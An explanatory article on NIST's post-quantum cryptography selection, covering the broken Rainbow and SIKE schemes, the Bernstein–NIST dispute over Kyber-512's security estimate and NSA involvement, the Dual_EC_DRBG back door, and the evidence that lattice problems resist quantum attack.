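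Both figures cover only key exchange. The 73% of connections that use post-quantum key exchange still rely on classical certificates to prove who is at the other end. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue the new kind of certificate by the end of March 2027, which would leave it nine months to meet its own deadline.

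## How did NIST choose the new standards?

The algorithms that agencies and companies are now adopting won a public contest that NIST opened in December 2016. Cryptographers submitted 82 schemes and then spent years trying to break one another's work. By late 2023 they had broken 33 of the 69 that NIST accepted, including a finalist and a scheme that NIST had called promising less than a month before they broke it.

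### The rules

The contest began with NIST's *Announcing Request for Nominations for Public-Key Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms* (2016), sixteen months after the NSA announced plans to change its own algorithms.

| Date | Stage | Schemes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Deadline for entries | 82 submitted, 69 accepted |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 7 finalists, 8 alternates |
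| July 2022 | First selections | 4 selected, 4 kept for a fourth round |
| August 2024 | First standards | 3 |
| March 2025 | Selection from the fourth round | 1 |

*Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, part of NIST's call for proposals, ranked security as the most important factor. The resources a design used came second, including computing time, memory and the number of bytes sent. NIST also wanted designs that were simple, flexible and free of obstacles to adoption, such as patents.

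An encryption scheme for general use had to stay secure even if an attacker could get other encrypted messages decrypted. A signature scheme had to resist forgery by someone who had collected up to 2⁶⁴ genuine signatures.

To compare schemes based on very different mathematics, NIST defined five security categories using older algorithms as benchmarks. Breaking a category 1 scheme must take at least as much computation as finding an AES-128 key by brute force, which NIST estimated at about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations on an ordinary computer. Categories 3 and 5 use AES-192 and AES-256 in the same way, while categories 2 and 4 are based on finding a collision in a 256-bit and a 384-bit hash function.

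The comparison is less exact than it looks because some attacks on lattice-based schemes need an enormous memory, and NIST did not specify how much reading from that memory adds to the difficulty of an attack. Alagic, Apon and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* that experts could therefore disagree about which category a scheme belongs in.

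### Why attack was the main test

Nobody has proved that any practical public-key scheme is hard to break. Designers can often prove the weaker claim that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a known mathematical problem. But that problem might be easy, or the proof might not apply at the parameter sizes people use. The proofs for FrodoKEM, one of the most cautiously designed lattice schemes, have this second limitation.

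A cryptographic scheme can be insecure even if it is based on an NP-hard problem, which is roughly one that no fast method is likely to solve in every case. Solving many quadratic equations at once is NP-hard, for example, but a scheme uses special cases with a hidden shortcut for the owner of the private key, and an attacker may find that shortcut too.

The best available evidence that a scheme is secure is that capable people have tried to break it and failed. NIST had used public contests to choose AES and the hash function SHA-3, and it again published every accepted design for anyone to attack. Cryptanalysts quickly broke many of them. In the first round, they recovered the secret in a scheme called Edon-K in less than a minute and forged signatures in another, WalnutDSA, in under a second.

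### Rainbow: a weekend on a laptop

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, lasted much longer. Research on attacking it had seemed to settle down after 2008, and NIST made it one of three signature finalists in 2020. Early in the third round, Ward Beullens found attacks that made its smallest version about a million times easier to break. Rainbow's designers argued that it still met NIST's requirements. In 2022, Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* described an attack that recovered a private key in an average of 53 hours.

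Rainbow's public key is a set of quadratic equations, and a signature is a solution to them for a target computed from the message. The version that Beullens broke has 64 equations in 96 unknowns. Its private key includes a hidden 32-dimensional space of vectors that all make every equation equal zero. Beullens picks a random vector x and calculates P(x + y) − P(x) − P(y), where P stands for the public equations. For a fixed x, this expression is linear in y. About one time in 15, it is zero for some nonzero hidden vector y. The attacker then has 64 linear equations that this vector must satisfy, and uses them to eliminate most of the unknowns. That leaves 63 quadratic equations in 31 unknowns, which a laptop can solve in about three and a half hours. If x was a wrong guess, there is no solution, and the attacker tries another. Once the attacker has one hidden vector, they can remove Rainbow's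 outer layer, and a much older attack quickly breaks what remains.

The weekend-long attack was on the second-round version of Rainbow. Rainbow's designers had slightly enlarged it for the third round, and Beullens estimated that breaking the new version would take 256 times as much work, or about a year and a half on the same laptop. That is still far too little work for a scheme meant to be as strong as AES-128. GeMSS, an alternate signature scheme, also suffered a severe attack in the third round, and NIST dropped both schemes.

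### The choices of July 2022

For key exchange, NIST had three similar lattice finalists, Kyber, NTRU and Saber, and intended to standardise only one. Alagic and colleagues were confident in the security of all three. They chose Kyber partly because they found its underlying mathematical problem "marginally more convincing" and because it was at or near the top in most speed tests. NIST was still negotiating with patent holders so that anyone could use Kyber, and warned that it might switch to NTRU if they had not signed agreements by the end of 2022. NTRU dates from 1996, and its designers had already given up their patents.

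NIST had also planned to pick at most one of two lattice signature schemes, Dilithium and Falcon, but chose both. Dilithium became the main recommendation because it is simpler and can sign with less than 9 kilobytes of working memory. Falcon's signatures are much smaller and fit in a single internet packet, which some applications require. But signing with Falcon uses floating-point arithmetic, where programming errors could weaken security, and may need too much memory for a smart card.

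The fourth selection, SPHINCS+, relies only on hash functions. NIST accepted its large, slow signatures so that it would still have a usable signature scheme if one mathematical discovery broke the others.

NIST also wanted a backup for key exchange that didn't use lattices, so it kept BIKE, HQC, Classic McEliece and SIKE for further study. It dropped FrodoKEM, which uses lattices without the extra algebraic structure in Kyber. Alagic and colleagues praised FrodoKEM's cautious design but thought BIKE, HQC and SIKE would be better backups, mainly because they performed better and differed more from Kyber.

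### SIKE: an hour on one core

NIST announced those decisions on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, a post on NIST's public forum, *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), drew attention to a new paper whose program had broken the smallest version of SIKE in 62 minutes on a single processor core. The larger versions took up to about 20 hours, according to Sutherland's *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022). Castryck and Decru cut the time for the smallest version to about ten minutes in a revision of their paper, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*.

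In SIKE, both sides start at the same public elliptic curve. Each follows a secret path of small steps to another curve and publishes the curve where it ends. Each also publishes where its path sends two agreed points, so that the other side can continue from there. Castryck and Decru use those points to test guesses about the path. They guess the first step or two, construct another curve from the guess, and join it to the published end curve to make a two-dimensional surface. The published points then determine a chain of further surfaces. By a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, the last surface splits back into two curves if the guess is correct, and it almost never does otherwise. The attacker can therefore confirm the path a little at a time. In the smallest version of SIKE, one side's path has 137 steps with about three choices at each. That makes roughly 2²¹⁷ possible paths,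 but the attack needs only a few hundred tests.

Sutherland notes that the published points had always been a concern, and other researchers had already used them to attack variants of SIKE. Alagic and colleagues discussed that work in July but saw no direct effect on SIKE, which they judged "promising" and in need of further study. The attack that broke SIKE relied on a theorem that was 25 years old, and the underlying protocol had been public for 11 years. A long record without a break is weaker evidence of security if specialists with the right tools have not studied the scheme. SQIsign, the isogeny signature scheme, publishes no such points, and the attack doesn't apply to it in any obvious way.

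### What the failure rate says about the survivors

Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted the schemes that had been broken by November 2023. He called a scheme broken if a published attack on the smallest version submitted in 2017 was clearly easier than breaking AES-128.

| Group of original submissions | Number | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
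| All accepted | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those, kept by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those, dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

(The 28 became 24 second-round candidates because some teams merged. The other two candidates were redesigned versions of schemes that NIST did not count on in their original form.)

Researchers demonstrated attacks on 20 of the 33 schemes counted as broken. For the other 13, they only estimated how many operations an attack would need, from 2³⁵, which a laptop could perform, to 2¹²¹, which is beyond any computer. The count leaves out schemes, including GeMSS, that attacks weakened but did not clearly push below the security threshold.

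The last two rows look bad for NIST, because the schemes it kept failed more than three times as often as those it dropped. Bernstein calculates that choosing at random would have done this badly less than 1% of the time, and suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security. But his calculation treats the failures as independent, which he acknowledges they were not. One line of attack broke four of the ten schemes, and another broke two that had merged, so the ten failures came from about six discoveries. Attackers also had more reason to study the schemes NIST had kept. Bernstein himself had a stake in the outcome, because he co-designed both SPHINCS+ and NTRU Prime, a lattice scheme that NIST rejected.

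The second row matters more to anyone who relies on the standards. A quarter of the schemes that survived a year of public attack were broken within the next five years, or about 6% a year. At that rate, a scheme would have a 30% chance of lasting another 20 years.

That figure is almost certainly too pessimistic for the winners. The pool included many new designs that had been studied little, while the winners have survived more years of attack by more people. Hash functions have been studied for much longer still. None of the breaks worked against lattice schemes in general, and most of the lattice schemes that were broken had unusual features or mistakes. But nobody can turn these differences into a reliable failure rate for the winners, because there are only four. The count also doesn't show how likely several of them are to fail together. Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon all use structured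 lattices, so a good enough attack on those could break all three.

### What the winners cost

On 13 August 2024 NIST published the first three standards: FIPS 203 for ML-KEM (formerly Kyber), FIPS 204 for ML-DSA (formerly Dilithium) and FIPS 205 for SLH-DSA (formerly SPHINCS+). Falcon will become FN-DSA. The table gives sizes in bytes for the smallest version of each scheme. Sizes for schemes without a final standard come from the 2022 submissions. In key exchange, one side sends a public key and the other replies with a ciphertext that carries the shared secret.

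| Scheme | Public key | Ciphertext | Signature | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-256, for comparison | 64 | 64 | 64 | Being replaced |
| ML-KEM | 800 | 768 | – | Standard |
| HQC | 2,249 | 4,481 | – | Selected |
| Classic McEliece | 261,120 | 128 | – | Not selected |
| SIKE | 330 | 346 | – | Broken |
| ML-DSA | 1,312 | – | 2,420 | Standard |
| FN-DSA | 897 | – | 666 | Selected |
| SLH-DSA, small | 32 | – | 7,856 | Standard |
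| SLH-DSA, fast | 32 | – | 17,088 | Standard |
| Rainbow | 161,600 | – | 66 | Broken |

(The smallest ML-DSA is in category 2, and the other new schemes in the table were designed for at least category 1.)

SIKE needed the fewest bytes of any key exchange in the third round, and GeMSS and Rainbow had the shortest signatures, at 33 and 66 bytes, but all three failed. Three cases don't establish a rule, though in two of them the features that made the scheme attractive also helped the attacker. Rainbow's layers made its signatures smaller than those of UOV, the simpler scheme it was based on, which has withstood attacks since 1999. GeMSS relied on modifications that were supposed to add security with little overhead.

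The best choice depends on how often each key, signature or ciphertext is sent over the network. A web server sends certificates in every new connection, so SLH-DSA signatures would add a lot of data there. For a manufacturer that signs a large software update once, an 8-kilobyte signature adds little to the download. Classic McEliece has tiny ciphertexts, but is practical only where the other side already has the public key.

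### Adding schemes that don't use lattices

In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a second key exchange, in case someone breaks ML-KEM. As in other code-based schemes, the receiver has to remove errors that the sender added deliberately, and with HQC this very rarely fails. An attacker who can observe enough failures may learn the private key, so the designers must show that failures are extremely rare. HQC's team derived a firm upper limit on the failure rate. The rival BIKE has ciphertexts about a third the size, but its failure rate was harder to pin down. NIST accepted HQC's larger ciphertexts, and HQC also needs less computing time than BIKE. In 2025 NIST expected to finish the HQC standard in 2027.

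FN-DSA has taken longer to standardize than the other algorithms NIST selected in 2022. It was apparently still unfinished in May 2026, when NIST (2026) left it off the list of signature standards that any future winner would join.

NIST opened a separate contest for more signature schemes in 2022, mainly to find some that don't use structured lattices. It accepted 40 entries in 2023, kept 14 in October 2024, and cut the field to nine in May 2026 (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). The nine included UOV and three related schemes. HAWK, the only lattice scheme among them, dropped out in July after an AI model helped find an attack that halved its effective key strength.

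The third round should last about two years, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026). If NIST then needs two more years to write a standard, as it did for ML-DSA, the standard will appear around 2030. That leaves little time before the 2031 federal deadline for signatures, so most agencies will have to start with the schemes NIST has already chosen.

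## Was NIST's selection open enough to be trusted?

NIST let anyone enter its contest and attack the entries, but it also took advice from the NSA in private. Daniel J. Bernstein, whose own lattice scheme NIST rejected, has spent years in court and on NIST's public forum trying to find out what that advice was. He questions whether the NSA sabotaged the selection, whether NIST documented its reasoning properly, and whether the chosen algorithms are sound. So far the evidence mainly supports his complaint about documentation, and poor documentation doesn't by itself show that the selection was sabotaged or that the algorithms are unsound.

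### The back door in a random-number standard

Much of the distrust comes from Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA designed and NIST standardised in 2006. Computers create keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys.

The standard fixed two points, P and Q, on the curve P-256. The generator holds a secret number s and multiplies both points by it. The point sQ supplies the output, and sP supplies the next secret number. Whoever chose the points could know a number d for which P = dQ, but anyone else would have to solve a discrete logarithm to find it. One block of output contains 30 of the 32 bytes of sQ's horizontal coordinate, so an eavesdropper can try all 65,536 values for the missing two. An eavesdropper who knows d can multiply the right candidate by it to get sP, and then predict everything the generator will produce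 next. A web server sends some random bytes openly at the start of a connection and may then use the same generator to create its private number for the key exchange, which the eavesdropper could then work out.

Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007, but NIST kept the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. According to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014), the documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately sabotaged the generator. NIST immediately advised against using it and removed it from the draft of a revised standard in April 2014. Nobody outside the NSA can prove that the agency knew d, but it never published how it chose the points.

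NIST (2014) also put its procedures for writing standards out for public comment and asked its main advisory committee to review them. When it opened the post-quantum contest two years later, it promised that its analysis would be "open and transparent to the public".

### What the released records show

In March 2022 Bernstein asked NIST for its records of the contest, including records of its meetings with the NSA. He sued that August. *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022), his blog post about the case, calls it his second lawsuit against the US government. (The first, in the 1990s, challenged export controls on encryption software.) NIST released nothing until after he sued, and he complained about this in a further request in January 2023, which MuckRock published as *Newer records regarding NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography*. That request led to another lawsuit. Bernstein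 (2025) described both lawsuits over the records as ongoing in April 2025, and no court seems to have published a ruling on either.

*NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights* summarises the records released under the Freedom of Information Act. The team behind NIST's post-quantum email address had more members from the NSA than from NIST, and the two agencies met frequently. In February 2018, while NIST was judging the first round, an NSA document praised lattices as well studied. The NSA's Morgan Stern also gave NIST a sentence saying that the lattice scheme NewHope was never more secure than Kyber, in a technical sense. NIST used almost the same words in its published reasons for dropping NewHope. NIST had publicly described the NSA's role as reviewing NIST's report and offering "minor editorial feedback".

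Some of this is less damning than it sounds. US law requires NIST to consult the NSA on security standards, and the team list dates from 2016, before anyone had submitted a scheme. The third-round report by Alagic and colleagues lists all fourteen authors under NIST divisions. Stern's sentence matters more because it helped to justify eliminating NewHope. But Kyber's lattices have less extra structure than NewHope's, so the advice would have been an odd way to steer NIST towards a weaker design. NIST should still have disclosed where the argument came from, especially since Bernstein says it is mathematically wrong.

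Secrecy also left ordinary mistakes uncorrected. NIST's internal 2021 comparison of the finalists credited Kyber with a Google and Cloudflare trial that had actually used NTRU. Bernstein (2023) called the comparison "particularly horrifying". There is no evidence that this error decided the contest, but outsiders could easily have corrected it if NIST had published the comparison.

### Kyber, NTRU and the patents

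Bernstein argues that NIST changed its criteria in ways that favoured Kyber over NTRU. In 2016 NIST said it preferred schemes that designers could easily adjust to different levels of security. NTRU comes in many sizes and Kyber in only three, but in 2020 NIST complained that too many versions made evaluation harder. NIST had also advised designers to concentrate on categories 1 to 3 and add one stronger version, but later criticised NTRU for having nothing in category 5. The NTRU team then added larger versions. These changes were unfair to people who had followed the original rules, though an agency that was learning as it went might have made the same changes.

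Bernstein has a better case about the smallest versions. NTRU-509 has public keys and ciphertexts of 699 bytes each, while Kyber-512 needs 800 and 768. NIST left NTRU-509 out of its performance comparison because it fell below security category 1 in a model that doesn't count memory access. Kyber-512 passed that test because its designers' central estimate for an attack was 2¹⁵¹ operations, above the threshold of 2¹⁴³. In April 2022, Matzov, an Israeli military cryptography unit, published an attack that it estimated would take only 2¹³⁷ operations. NIST kept Kyber-512, arguing that the attack's memory access had to be counted after all.

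In 2020 NIST set four conditions for replacing its simple count of operations with another measure, and called meeting them a "fairly tall order". Bernstein (2023), in *NIST's criteria for attack-cost metrics*, questioned whether the new argument met them. Counting memory is reasonable because real attackers must pay for it, but NIST should have applied the same measure to both schemes.

Bernstein's complaint about patents is partly about timing. NTRU Prime's *Are small lattice-based cryptosystems patented?* lists patents that might cover schemes like Kyber. The designers of those schemes did not hold these patents, so they could not give them up. In *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms*, Moody (2022) announced on 30 November that all parties to NIST's two licence agreements had signed. The licences let anyone use Kyber royalty-free in software that follows NIST's standard. Bernstein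 asked whether they would protect a company that used Kyber before the standard existed, and what NIST was doing about the other patents on the list.

He estimates that choosing Kyber gave attackers three more years of traffic to record, because NIST could have told people to use NTRU in 2021, whereas the Kyber licences would take effect only with the standard in 2024. That assumes organisations would have adopted NTRU before NIST finished standardising it. Some might have, because OpenSSH, a widely used program for controlling remote computers, was already using NTRU Prime by default in 2023. But most government agencies and their suppliers would have waited for the standard.

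### Adding or multiplying

NIST explained its decision on Kyber-512 in December 2022. Ray Perlner, a member of its team, started from Matzov's estimate of 2¹³⁷, which is 6 bits short of the target (each bit doubles the work). He cited the NTRU and NTRU Prime teams and wrote that memory access added something like 20 to 40 bits, which would put the total between 2¹⁵⁷ and 2¹⁷⁷, well above the target. Bernstein asked in the same thread whether NIST really meant 177, but got no answer.

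The following October, Bernstein (2023), in *Kyber security level?*, accused NIST of the basic mistake of multiplying where it should have added. The attack repeats one step many times, each time doing some calculation and fetching some data from memory. If an attack had 1,000 repetitions, each with 10 seconds of calculation and 100 seconds of fetching, it would take 110,000 seconds. Multiplying the total calculation time, 10,000 seconds, by the 100 for fetching would give a million instead.

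Bernstein illustrated the error with the best attack known in 2020. By a simplified estimate, the attack takes about 2¹¹⁸ repetitions against Kyber-512. These use 2¹⁵¹ operations in total, plus memory access that he estimated as equivalent to 2¹⁵⁴ operations, for a sum just over 2¹⁵⁴. NIST's method would instead multiply 2¹⁵¹ by 2⁴⁰ to get 2¹⁹¹, which is too high by 37 bits, or a factor of more than 100 billion. He believed the 2⁴⁰ came from a table for a version of NTRU Prime, where it was the estimate for memory access in one repetition, and NIST had in effect applied it to every operation.

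On these figures, the margin over AES-128 was 11 bits before Matzov's improvements. Matzov claimed they saved 14 bits, of which Perlner attributed about 5 to faster calculation. If the other 9 also reduced the memory cost, Kyber-512's security level would be roughly 2¹⁴⁵, only 2 bits above the AES-128 target.

Perlner replied that Bernstein's two totals were not comparable because the 151 includes extra repetitions that a real attack needs beyond the simplified 2¹¹⁸, while the 154 leaves them out. Those repetitions also need memory access, so the memory estimate must rise too. Christopher Peikert, a leading lattice researcher, agreed and called Bernstein's central accusation "categorically incorrect". Perlner added that NIST had never endorsed 2¹⁹¹ and had cited the 40 bits as one of several imperfect estimates.

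The memory estimate should rise only by the part of the 33-bit gap between 118 and 151 that comes from extra repetitions. Oscar Smith, another participant in Bernstein's thread, understood each repetition to need about 2²⁵ computational operations. That would leave 8 bits for extra repetitions and raise the memory estimate from 2¹⁵⁴ to about 2¹⁶². If those figures are right, Bernstein's estimate was too low, but the error from NIST's method was much larger.

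John Schanck, who worked on both Kyber and NTRU, wrote in *Structure of memory access in sieving*, a later thread that Bernstein started, that NIST's high estimate of 40 bits was mistaken and might rest on a misreading of the NTRU Prime documentation. But he thought the lower figure of 20 bits was enough to support NIST's conclusion. Schanck also corrected one of his own estimates after other cryptanalysts found an error, cutting the work needed to move data in the attack from 2¹⁵² to 2¹⁴².

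NIST left the October discussion after ten days, saying that only Bernstein saw a significant error. In December 2023 it published a new estimate of about 2¹⁴⁷ operations if memory is ignored and 2¹⁶⁰ if it is included, which Zhao, Ding and Yang quote in *Sieving with Streamed Memory Access*. The operation count rose because researchers had questioned whether Matzov's method worked as described. The allowance for memory fell to 13 bits, below the range NIST had given a year earlier. The total still leaves a margin of 17 bits.

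Later research has made memory a less dependable source of security. Jaques (2024), in *Memory adds no cost to lattice sieving*, found that for very large lattices, a three-dimensional computer with the right layout could avoid almost all the difficulty that memory adds to an attack. At the sizes Kyber uses, Jaques estimated that memory still adds 7 to 23 bits of security. Adding 7 bits to Matzov's estimate of 137 would put it just above the target.

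The dispute matters less in practice than it might seem. Bernstein put all the Bitcoin mining of 2022 at about 2¹¹¹ operations. At that rate, 2¹³⁷ operations would take 67 million years, even if memory access added no work. John Mattsson, a cryptographer at Ericsson, therefore thought it hardly mattered whether Kyber-512 was slightly stronger or weaker than AES-128, and wanted its smaller messages. Moody's announcement had already recommended the next size up, Kyber-768, as the default. A mistake of a few bits would matter mainly if it were part of a larger mistake, because Kyber-512 users would have less protection against future improvements in the attacks.

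### Could the NSA have hidden a weakness in Kyber?

Bernstein doesn't allege a back door. After New Scientist reported that he did, Bernstein (2023) wrote that he found a back door much less plausible than the NSA promoting algorithms weak enough for the agency to break. DES is a precedent, since the NSA persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough.

The trick in Dual_EC_DRBG would be hard to repeat in Kyber. The NSA supplied that generator's two points without showing where they came from. A team of mostly European academics and company researchers designed Kyber and published reasons for its fixed numbers, which mainly make the arithmetic fast. Kyber's largest public component is a grid of apparently random numbers. The software generates a new grid for every key by expanding a fresh random seed with a hash function, so nobody can prepare a secret shortcut in advance. NIST also published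 at least 43 sets of comments on the draft standard (*Public Comments on draft FIPS 203*, 2023).

Mattsson couldn't see why the NSA would expose American companies and agencies to foreign spies by weakening the standard. Another participant replied by citing Juniper, a network equipment maker whose firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2015, Juniper disclosed that an intruder had altered the firewalls' software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced the point Q, which could let someone else use the back door. So the NSA had plausibly taken such a risk before, and it had gone wrong.

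The NSA uses Kyber to protect US government secrets, but its rules for national security systems allow only the largest version, Kyber-1024. This is good evidence against a flaw that affects every version. It provides little evidence for or against Bernstein's suspicion, because an agency that could break only the smallest version would make the same rule.

An open contest can't rule out that the NSA knows an unpublished attack on structured lattices and was content to see them win. But it makes such an attack harder to keep secret, because anyone can study the same design, including foreign intelligence services. Matzov, for example, published its attack while NIST was still deciding.

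## How sure can anyone be that lattice problems resist quantum computers?

Nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, or even for ordinary ones. People trust ML-KEM and ML-DSA because theorems link them to older lattice problems and because everyone who has tried to break these standards has failed. A quantum algorithm published in November 2026 weakened the case for the structured lattices that both standards use, although no conceivable machine could come close to running it against them.

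### Equations with small errors

Both standards rely on versions of learning with errors (LWE), a problem that the computer scientist Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The secret is a list s of n whole numbers. An attacker sees a table A of random numbers and a list b, where

b = As + e (mod q).

Here e is a list of small random errors, and "mod q" means that only the remainder after dividing by q counts. The attacker has to find s.

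In a toy version with q = 97, suppose the secret is (7, 12). The owner picks random coefficients, computes the exact answers, then adds 1 to some and subtracts 1 from others.

| Coefficients | Exact answer | Error | Published answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 61 | 20 | +1 | 21 |
| 80, 14 | 49 | −1 | 48 |
| 45, 39 | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| 9, 72 | 54 | −1 | 53 |

In the first row, 23 × 7 + 61 × 12 is 893, which leaves a remainder of 20. The public key consists of the coefficients and the published answers.

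To send one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the rows. The first three, for example, add up to the coefficients (51, 17) and the answer 77. The sender transmits these numbers unchanged for a 0, but for a 1 first adds 48, about half of 97, to the answer, which wraps around to 28. The owner calculates that 51 × 7 + 17 × 12 leaves a remainder of 76 when divided by 97. An answer of 77 is off by only 1, so the bit is 0. An answer of 28 is off by 49, about as far from correct as possible, so the bit is 1.

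Without the errors, an attacker could find the secret from any two rows by ordinary elimination. With them, elimination on the first two rows gives (82, 6), far from the secret (7, 12), because it multiplies the rows by large numbers, which also enlarges the errors. An attacker could still try all 9,409 possible pairs, but trying every possibility is hopeless against ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, which has 512 secret numbers and uses q = 3,329.

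A list of answers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The lists of exact answers for every possible secret, together with every list that differs from one of them by multiples of q, form a regular grid of points called a lattice. The published answers give a point just beside one of these grid points, and anyone who can find that grid point can work out the secret.

### How ML-KEM shrinks its keys

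ML-KEM generates a large table from a short list of numbers. With the list 5, 1, 7, 2, the table would be:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2 | −7 | −1 |
| 1 | 5 | −2 | −7 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

Each row is the one above shifted one place to the right, and the number that drops off the end returns at the front with its sign changed. Multiplying by this block is the same as multiplying polynomials under the rule that x⁴ equals −1. ML-KEM uses the rule that x²⁵⁶ equals −1, which gives a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree 256. There, 256 numbers determine all 65,536 entries of a block, and one multiplication produces 256 noisy equations, enough to carry a 256-bit secret.

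ML-KEM-512 arranges four of these blocks in a two-by-two square, and the larger versions use three-by-three and four-by-four squares. The number of blocks along each side is called the rank. The resulting grids are called module lattices, and the simplest, with rank 1, are called ideal lattices.

The ML-KEM-512 public key contains 512 numbers of 12 bits each, or 768 bytes, and a 32-byte seed from which anyone can regenerate the blocks. FrodoKEM, which uses LWE without any such structure, needs 9,616 bytes in its smallest version. For years, the structure seemed to make keys smaller with almost no loss of security, because the most practical attacks ignore it, as Ryan (2026) points out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

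### What the best practical attack costs

Those attacks use lattice reduction, which replaces the long arrows that define a grid with shorter ones that define the same grid. For example, suppose a grid is defined by the arrows (5, 2) and (12, 5). Subtracting the first twice from the second leaves (2, 1). Subtracting (2, 1) twice from (5, 2) leaves (1, 0), and subtracting (1, 0) twice from (2, 1) leaves (0, 1). The grid is therefore ordinary squared paper, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are its shortest arrows.

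Finding the shortest arrow is easy in two dimensions, but an attack on ML-KEM-512 involves about a thousand. The attacker builds a lattice in which the errors and the secret together form an unusually short arrow, then uses an algorithm called BKZ to search for it. BKZ groups the arrows that describe the lattice into overlapping blocks, finds the shortest arrow within each, and repeats until the description stops improving. Larger blocks give better results but take exponentially more work. Against ML-KEM-512, each block needs about 405 arrows.

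Most of the work goes into finding the shortest arrow in a block of size β, and the fastest known method for that is sieving. The attacker collects a list of arrows and looks for pairs whose difference is shorter than either. Two arrows of equal length form such a pair if the angle between them is below 60 degrees, which has a probability of about (3/4)^(β/2). The list therefore needs about (4/3)^(β/2), or 2^(0.2075β), arrows. Comparing every pair would take 2^(0.415β) steps, but sorting the arrows by direction first reduces this to 2^(0.292β).

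With β at 405, the list has 2⁸⁴ arrows and the search takes 2¹¹⁸ steps, the source of the simplified estimate in the argument over Kyber-512. A quantum computer could speed up the search for pairs with methods related to Grover's algorithm. That lowers the exponent to about 0.265β and the total to 2¹⁰⁷ steps, not counting the extra work of error correction.

These exponents come from heuristics that work well in experiments on smaller lattices, and they have changed before. Researchers cut the exponent for ordinary computers from 0.415 in 2008 to 0.292 by 2016, which lowered the estimated security of a block size of 405 by about 50 bits. Published estimates have been much steadier since then, and recent disputes have been over far smaller amounts.

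### What Regev's theorem guarantees

In 2005, Regev gave a more theoretical reason for confidence. He proved that anyone who could solve random LWE problems could also use a quantum computer to find fairly short arrows in every lattice of dimension n, including the hardest. So if finding such arrows is hard for quantum computers in even some of these lattices, random LWE problems are hard too. Factoring has no comparable theorem, so RSA users have to hope that their way of picking primes doesn't produce numbers that are unusually easy to factor.

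The theorem's guarantee is too weak to determine how large a real key should be. The conversion from one problem to the other runs the LWE attack many times. Suppose, for illustration, that solving the problem on the hardest lattices takes 2¹⁵⁰ steps and the conversion runs the attack 2¹⁰⁰ times. The theorem would then guarantee only that each run takes at least 2⁵⁰ steps, which a determined hobbyist could carry out.

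ML-KEM doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Regev's proof requires errors that grow with √n, and for n = 512 their typical size would be about 18. In ML-KEM-512 the errors in the public key lie between −3 and 3, because larger ones would require a larger q and longer keys. The version of the theorem for structured lattices also gives weaker assurance, since it shows only that Module-LWE is at least as hard as the hardest problems on *module* lattices. If those problems turn out to be easy, the theorem will no longer be a reason to think ML-KEM is secure.

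The theorem also doesn't establish how hard lattice problems are. Some researchers had derived lower limits on the time needed to find the shortest arrow by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so those limits have lost their support. LWE never depended on them, because they applied to exact or nearly exact answers, while Regev's reduction concerns rough ones. The security estimates for ML-KEM don't depend on the hypothesis either, since they are based on how much computation known attacks require.

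The refutation did give attackers a new tool. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at the cryptographer Nigel Smart's prompting, describes an attack that rewrites a structured LWE problem as a network of yes-or-no constraints and applies the new solving method. In the basic case, every secret number is 0 or 1. With 512 of them and errors spread over eight values, the attack would take roughly 2⁷⁶⁰ steps if the unknown constant in its running-time formula is 1, while trying every secret would take 2⁵¹². The attack becomes faster only at sizes that Smart calls astronomical.

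There has been a similar scare over unstructured LWE. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, proved that an ordinary computer can solve some versions in 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. That is technically less than exponential, but the divisor, ln ln n, is only 1.8 for n = 512 and doesn't reach 4 until n passes 10²³. Hu notes that the analysis doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM.

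### How hard have people tried?

Cryptanalysts have been attacking lattice problems with classical computers for decades. A fast method of lattice reduction appeared in 1982, and they soon used it to break ciphers. They have been attacking the lattice scheme NTRU since 1996. This record is evidence of how well lattice problems resist classical attacks, because cryptanalysts could run their programs on small examples and see when a method worked better than theory predicted.

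Quantum attacks have had much less attention. Few people know both lattices and quantum algorithms well, and none of them can run a large experiment. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought that too few people had analysed even the older public-key problems to be certain that no good attacks remained, and he was more worried about lattices and codes (Cryptography Engineering blog, 2026).

Researchers looking for a quantum attack have also had an obvious place to start. Shor's algorithm finds a hidden pattern among numbers that can be added in any order. In 2002 Regev showed that a quantum computer could solve certain lattice problems if it could find a hidden shift among the rotations and reflections of a polygon, where order matters. In this "dihedral coset problem", the computer is given many quantum states, each combining a 0 attached to a random number x with a 1 attached to x + s, and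 has to find s. Greg Kuperberg found an algorithm whose running time is exponential in only the square root of the length of the numbers. But for a lattice of dimension n, Regev's conversion produces numbers about n² bits long, so the exponent is again about n and the algorithm gives no advantage.

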